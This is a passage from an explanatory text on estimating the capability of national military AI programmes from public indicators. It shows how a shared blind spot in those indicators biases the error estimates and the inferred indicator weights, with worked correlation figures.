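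| Evidence | Error if independent | Error with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Three public indicators | 8 | 17 |
| Twelve public indicators of similar quality | 4 | 16 |
| Three public indicators and one observed exercise | 7 | 11 |

The last row assumes that a foreign observer has watched the force in an exercise and estimated its capability with a typical error of 15 points. Secrecy about contracts does not affect what the observer saw, so this estimate reduces the uncertainty far more than nine extra public indicators do, even though it is less precise than a count of renewals appears to be. If the observer put the force at 80, the combined estimate would rise from 62 to 72.

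A shared blind spot can also corrupt the weights. Analysts usually have to estimate these from how closely the indicators move together across many countries or years. Suppose the correlation is 0.72 between contracts and staff, 0.63 between contracts and chips, and 0.56 between staff and chips. If the errors are independent, the correlation between contracts and hidden capability is:

√(0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56) = 0.90

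The same method gives 0.80 for staff and 0.70 for chips. If some countries hide both their staff and their chips, and this raises the correlation between those two from 0.56 to 0.72, the results become 0.79 for contracts, 0.91 for staff and 0.79 for chips. Staff numbers then appear to be the best indicator, and contracts appear no better than chips, although contracts are as good an indicator as before. This happens because the error that staff and chips share raises the results for both.

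Real data would bring more problems. Only a few countries have substantial military AI programmes and publish much about them, so any estimated correlations would be very uncertain. The hidden quantity in the model is also just whatever the indicators have in common, which might be the size of the armed forces or the openness of the government rather than capability. Dividing by the number of troops would reduce the effect of size. To check that the hidden quantity is capability, the analyst would have to compare it with something close to performance, such as hit rates or exercise results, for at least a few forces.
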